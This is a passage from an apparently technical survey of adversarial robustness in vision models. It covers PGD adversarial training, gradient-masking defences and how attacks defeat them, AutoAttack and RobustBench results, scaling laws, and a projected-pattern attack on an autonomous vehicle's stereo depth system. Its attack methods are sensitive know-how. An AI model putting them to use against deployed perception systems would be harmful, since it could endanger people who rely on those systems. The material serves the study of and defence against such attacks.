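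Outsiders can't compute an input gradient for the largest commercial models because the weights are secret. They have to make a perturbation on another network and hope it transfers, or query the model many times, so a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. Scale has clearly made models better at handling ordinary damage, but there is no comparable evidence that it has removed their weakness to changes chosen to fool them.

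### Errors on easy pictures

Current models also make visual mistakes on undamaged pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with pictures. The questions come in groups of four that call for the same skill but differ in wording, names or picture layout, and may have different correct answers. The study did not test pixel perturbations.

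Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
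| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70 percent of the time. It does better than that because it tends to fail the same few questions on every try. But failing one question hardly predicts failing the others in its group. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few failures. So a small change to a question can make many models fail, as a transferred perturbation can, but the experiment doesn't show whether the causes are related.

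Errors of visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions or directions caused 31 percent and miscounted objects 23 percent, more than any other perception errors. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84 percent of cases. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for all 16 answers fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions. This suggests that the language model often can't make up for visual details missing from the encoder's output.

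These figures overstate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one earlier model fail.

### How people compare

Kelly and colleagues also gave people the candidate questions. People did best on vision (84 percent correct) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76 percent), the reverse of the models' order.

On heavily distorted pictures, people no longer have a general advantage. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich called the networks of the time "decidedly subhuman" in this respect. For LAION-C, 19 students looked at each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 classes. The best of 58 models was far ahead of the best student on stickers, geometric shapes, and light and dark squares. The two were roughly level on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on vertical lines at the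 highest severity. Comparing the best model with the best student doesn't show how a typical model performs.

The models and the students also made different mistakes. The agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means they got exactly the same pictures wrong. A model can therefore match human accuracy while relying on different features of the picture, possibly including the background.

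Perturbations designed to fool networks can also influence people. In an experiment that Vijay Veerabadran and others reported in 2023, viewers compared two altered copies of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, although neither showed one. They picked the copy perturbed towards "cat" more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. This was a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas perturbations of the same size make a network confidently report the wrong object. Still, it suggests that some of the faint patterns networks use also carry a little meaning for people, as we would expect from the account based on fragile features.

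### A pattern on a real vehicle

Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually can't edit an image's pixels but can change what the camera records. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

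The system was estimating distance, not choosing a label. It used two cameras side by side, which record the same point at slightly different positions. The distance is

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / difference in position

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres, the position of a point 12 metres away differs by 10 pixels between the two pictures. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, find a difference of 15 pixels and calculate a distance of 8 metres.

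The pattern that causes this failure is plainly visible, and a striped fence can cause the same error by accident. The failure doesn't depend on thousands of faint changes lining up with a gradient. Rampazzi's team found the weakness in conventional matching algorithms as well as in neural networks. To correct it, they changed how the software handles repeated patterns instead of adding training pictures, and tested the changes in simulations and on a real vehicle.

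## Training on worst-case changes and what it costs

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training pictures and leaves the network's answers around them unconstrained. Adversarial training uses the most harmful version of each picture that the limit allows. If y is the correct label of picture x, the quantity to lower is the average, over all training pictures, of

the largest value of loss(x + r, y) for any permitted r

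Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated training on worst-case changes as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change to the image that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower that loss.

### The two searches

For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the inner search works like this:

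1. Add a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.

This is projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer search then makes an ordinary weight update, using the altered picture with its correct label. The inner search has to start again at every update because the weights have changed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an update with ten moves takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

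For smooth functions, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the largest loss with respect to the weights is the gradient at the worst perturbation, held fixed. The outer search can therefore use this gradient even though each new set of weights has a new worst perturbation. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss under attack still fell steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The end points were far apart but had almost the same loss, so a single run is usually good enough.

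When the limit on changes to the image was large, networks trained on attacks that take a single gradient-sign step learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce, but had no robustness to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8 percent of the test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. It classified 87.3 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training.

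### The penalty in a linear classifier

With logistic regression, the inner search has an exact answer. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the score be w·x + b, so that the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). As with any linear score, moving every pixel value by ε in its harmful direction lowers y(w·x + b) by ε times the L1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. The largest loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

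Goodfellow and colleagues derived this in 2014, but their printed formula also multiplies the penalty by y, which gives the penalty the wrong sign when y is −1.

The left-or-right classifier shows what the penalty does. After 100 training steps, the difference between its two rows is w = (4.9, −4.9, 4.9, −4.9). Adding (60, 0, −60, 0) to w made the classifier much easier to fool without changing its training loss.

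| Weights | ‖w‖₁ | Ordinary loss | Largest loss for ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 steps | 19.6 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| With (60, 0, −60, 0) added | 129.8 | 0.13 | 3.27 |

Adversarial training would quickly shrink the added weights.

The usual way to keep weights small is to add a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, and that penalty remains however large the margin is. Training on worst-case changes puts the penalty inside the exponential, where it is subtracted from the margin. Doubling all the weights doubles both, so the loss can still approach zero as the weights grow if the margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁. In the example, this is possible for any ε below 0.1. At 0.1, an attacker can turn both training pictures into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then have an average loss below 0.69, the loss from guessing.

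Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference on MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for a maxout network, but an ordinary L1 penalty on its first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025. One reason is that a single perturbation can't line up with every row of the weight matrix at once, so the penalty overestimates how much damage a perturbation can do.

In a deep network, the input gradient of the difference between two logits replaces w, as long as the network stays close to linear. Adversarial training then has to make the L1 norm of that gradient small compared with the margin.

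### What changes in the trained network

Adversarial training shrinks the gradients. In the ResNet-50 networks that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, it made the response predicted by the local matrix about 40 times smaller. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, also found robust networks much smoother than ordinary ones of the same design, at the output and in the hidden layers.

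Training on worst-case changes cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network on digits altered by 0.25 per pixel from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The network's first-layer weights also became concentrated in smaller areas of the picture and easier to interpret, although this was judged from images of the weights rather than measured.

Training on worst-case changes also makes a network's input gradients resemble objects. Attacks follow the gradient, so the altered pictures partly show what it contains. Against an ordinary network, the change looks like faint noise. When Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network, at least two of the three people who judged each picture chose the same wrong label as the network for about 280 of the 10,000 altered pictures, so the attack had produced something people recognised. This evidence is indirect and covers only the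 most successful attacks.

Robust networks are also less confident than their accuracy warrants. Croce and colleagues found an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for networks trained against L-infinity changes, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Multiplying all the logits by a suitable constant removes much of the gap.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the 2 by 2 network. A very small change to a pixel then has no effect, so the input gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, however large a change is allowed. The network can still be fooled, even though PGD makes it look perfectly robust. Darkening the left column of (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) by 0.051 and brightening the right column by the same amount gives a picture that rounds to uniform grey,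 which the network labels "right". Rounding raises the smallest successful change only from 0.0375 to just over 0.05.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to attack such defences. The attacker includes the rounding in the forward calculation but skips it in the backward one, as if it left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction. If a defence makes random changes to the picture, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them.

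"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all without proofs of robustness. Seven depended on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Four of the seven fell to 0 percent accuracy. Adversarial training was one of the two that didn't depend on hidden gradients, and it kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

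Test results should raise suspicion if an attack that ignores the gradient beats one that uses it, or if a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps. The attack's success rate should also rise with the limit on how much the image can change, and reach 100 percent when there is no limit, since the attacker can then replace the whole picture.

A network can also hide its gradient by accident. Multiplying W₂ in the 2 by 2 network by 100 changes no label, but the margin for the left-brighter picture rises from 1.5 to 150. The probability of the wrong label is then about 10⁻⁶⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Backpropagation starts from the difference between the probabilities and the correct answer, so the whole gradient is zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem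 in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 79.67 percent under an attack on the usual loss, but 40.22 percent under a wider set of attacks. Their remedy is to attack a different quantity,

−(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined four attacks that fail in different ways into AutoAttack:

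- PGD on the usual loss, with a step size that halves when progress slows
- the same search on the new quantity, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and never uses the gradient

AutoAttack's attacks don't need to be tuned for each network, which removes one common cause of weak tests. For 48 of 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One network had 89.48 percent accuracy under the first attack and 0 percent under the second.

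Weak tests can still exaggerate progress. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 has an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 56.96 percent under a single gradient-sign step, 49.12 percent under 20 steps of PGD, and 44.28 percent under AutoAttack. Their addition to the network raises accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3 under AutoAttack.

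RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every submitted network. It excludes networks whose input gradients are generally zero, that give random outputs, or that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard test is reliable for them. It also marks a result as doubtful if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The original paper for one such network reported 52.4 percent accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 percent, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.4 percent.

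Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes an attack by Guo and others that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It also cites work by Kassis and others on defences that clean each picture with a diffusion model before classifying it. The apparent robustness of these defences collapsed once the attackers computed the gradient correctly.

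### Where the results stand

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) traces progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where robust accuracy rose from 44 percent for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71 percent six years later. Bunzel (2026) covers 186 robust networks from RobustBench, including some trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and compares each with an ordinary network of exactly the same design where a published figure exists. Figures below are percentages, except the counts of networks and the clean accuracy lost, which is in percentage points.

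| Test | Networks | Mean clean | Mean robust | Mean clean accuracy lost | Most robust network: clean | Most robust network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 (41 networks) | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 (9 networks) | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 (10 networks) | 75.13 | 44.78 |
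| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 (30 networks) | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The loss on ImageNet averages 8.5 points, but individual results range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The average may be too low, because the ordinary networks were trained with their original recipes, and newer recipes give better results.

The most robust network in each row uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a change made after adversarial training. It finds the average of each channel over the training set and blocks small variations around that average from reaching the next layer. The record CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has the same design and almost the same clean accuracy as a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that reached 73.71 percent robust accuracy without this step. The gain of 1.6 points is doubtful because a blocked variation has a gradient of zero, which can make gradient-based attacks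 fail even if the network is no more robust. The record network's robust accuracy also falls to 73.10 percent when RobustBench counts attacks beyond AutoAttack, though the older network may not have faced the same extra attacks.

Progress on this leaderboard has been slow since then. According to Bunzel, the newest network on it dates from 2024.

### Data, generated pictures and size

Croce and colleagues found that extra training data improves both clean and robust accuracy. CIFAR-10's training set is small, so researchers now add pictures from image generators.

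Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million learned numbers, on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the loss under attack to the formula

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of learned numbers, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better generated pictures lower both B and E.

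According to the fit, earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data used. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million learned numbers reached 71.59 percent robust accuracy, almost one percentage point more than the earlier network, which had 267 million. A network trained only on generated pictures reached 71.7 percent. The best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71 percent robust accuracy and 93.68 percent clean accuracy.

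The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited perfect pictures. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors available in 2024. This estimate of computation is at best a rough guide, because it extrapolates far beyond runs that ended near 74 percent. Debenedetti and colleagues had already found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than ordinary training.

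To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 altered pictures that their best network got wrong. On average, the three labelled about 64 percent correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Excluding those, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5 percent. A limit of 8/255 therefore allows changes that are too large for some small photographs, and a perfect score on the benchmark would require a network to give labels that people would reject.

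If people labelled all the other altered pictures correctly, their accuracy would be 90.5 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but 90.5 percent isn't a measure of human robust accuracy, because the three people were members of the research team and nobody designed the perturbations to fool them.

Zimmerli (2025) studied 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that larger collections of real pictures helped less than larger networks. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percent on average, and a network ten times as large reduced it by 13.4 percent. The attacks were random changes, masks, corruptions and changes of style. None of them used the gradient, so the figures don't predict robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

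### Why clean accuracy falls

One explanation for the lower accuracy is that a robust classifier can't rely on fragile features. In the earlier example with the numbers u and v, a classifier that has to withstand L2 changes of 0.1 must give up v, which is almost always right, and rely on u, which is right only 84 percent of the time. More data can't recover the lost accuracy. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and others that similarly concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent.

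Another explanation is that robust classification is harder to learn. The network has to give the right label throughout a small box around each picture, which can require a much more complicated boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. If the task is harder, larger networks and more data should reduce the loss of accuracy.

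Most of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network lost on CIFAR-10 was avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has clean accuracy about 2 points below the 95 to 96 percent of ordinary networks with similar designs, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher than the 2017 network's. The remaining gap is harder to judge because ordinary networks also improve with size and data, and the best reach 99.5 percent. A fair test would train an ordinary network of the same design on the same generated pictures.

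Adversarial training can even improve accuracy on unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a large maxout network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 1.14 to 0.78 percent. Digits are an easy case, though, because a robust rule can classify them very accurately.

Invalid pictures may also contribute to the loss of accuracy. If the inner search turns a picture of a cat into something that looks like a dog, training still teaches the network to call it a cat. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that this happens during training as well as testing. If so, a smaller limit should reduce accuracy less, as it does for the L2 networks in the table, but the other two explanations also predict this.

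On ImageNet, adversarial training still causes a large loss of clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1 percent, and adversarial training lowers this to 64.0 percent in the experiments of *Generalist++* (2025). That paper's method, designed to ease the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, raises clean accuracy to 65.5 percent and robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Another approach is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one, as MixedNUTS does. Its clean accuracy of 95.2 percent is the highest of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks trained for 8/255.

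### Whether robustness carries over

The penalty in the linear case shows why protecting against one kind of change may not protect against another. For example, the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L1 norm.

| Limit on the perturbation | Largest drop in score for (4, 0, 0, 0) | Largest drop for (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity size 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 size 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
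| L1 size 0.1 (sum of all the changes, ignoring signs) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Training against L-infinity changes penalises both classifiers equally, even though the first is twice as sensitive as the second to L2 changes and four times as sensitive to L1 changes. Athalye and colleagues therefore warn that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited protection against attacks measured in other ways.

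The results are better against ordinary damage. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted pictures and on similar pictures from other sources, partly because clean accuracy often rises with robust accuracy. Networks trained against L2 changes gained the most on corrupted pictures. Networks trained against L-infinity changes were worse than ordinary ones at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their classes. Zimmerli found that adversarial training helped ResNet-50 networks handle changes in structure but not changes in colour.

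Networks do much worse in worst-case tests that combine several kinds of attack. Talluri cites a 2023 study by Dai and others that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging combination for each network, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

Training against several kinds of change at once protects a network more widely, but it can reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures more than training against one kind does. *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) lists two 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The one trained against L1 changes alone classifies 87.06 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes classifies 81.74 percent. Their training methods also differ, so the wider protection may not explain the whole gap.
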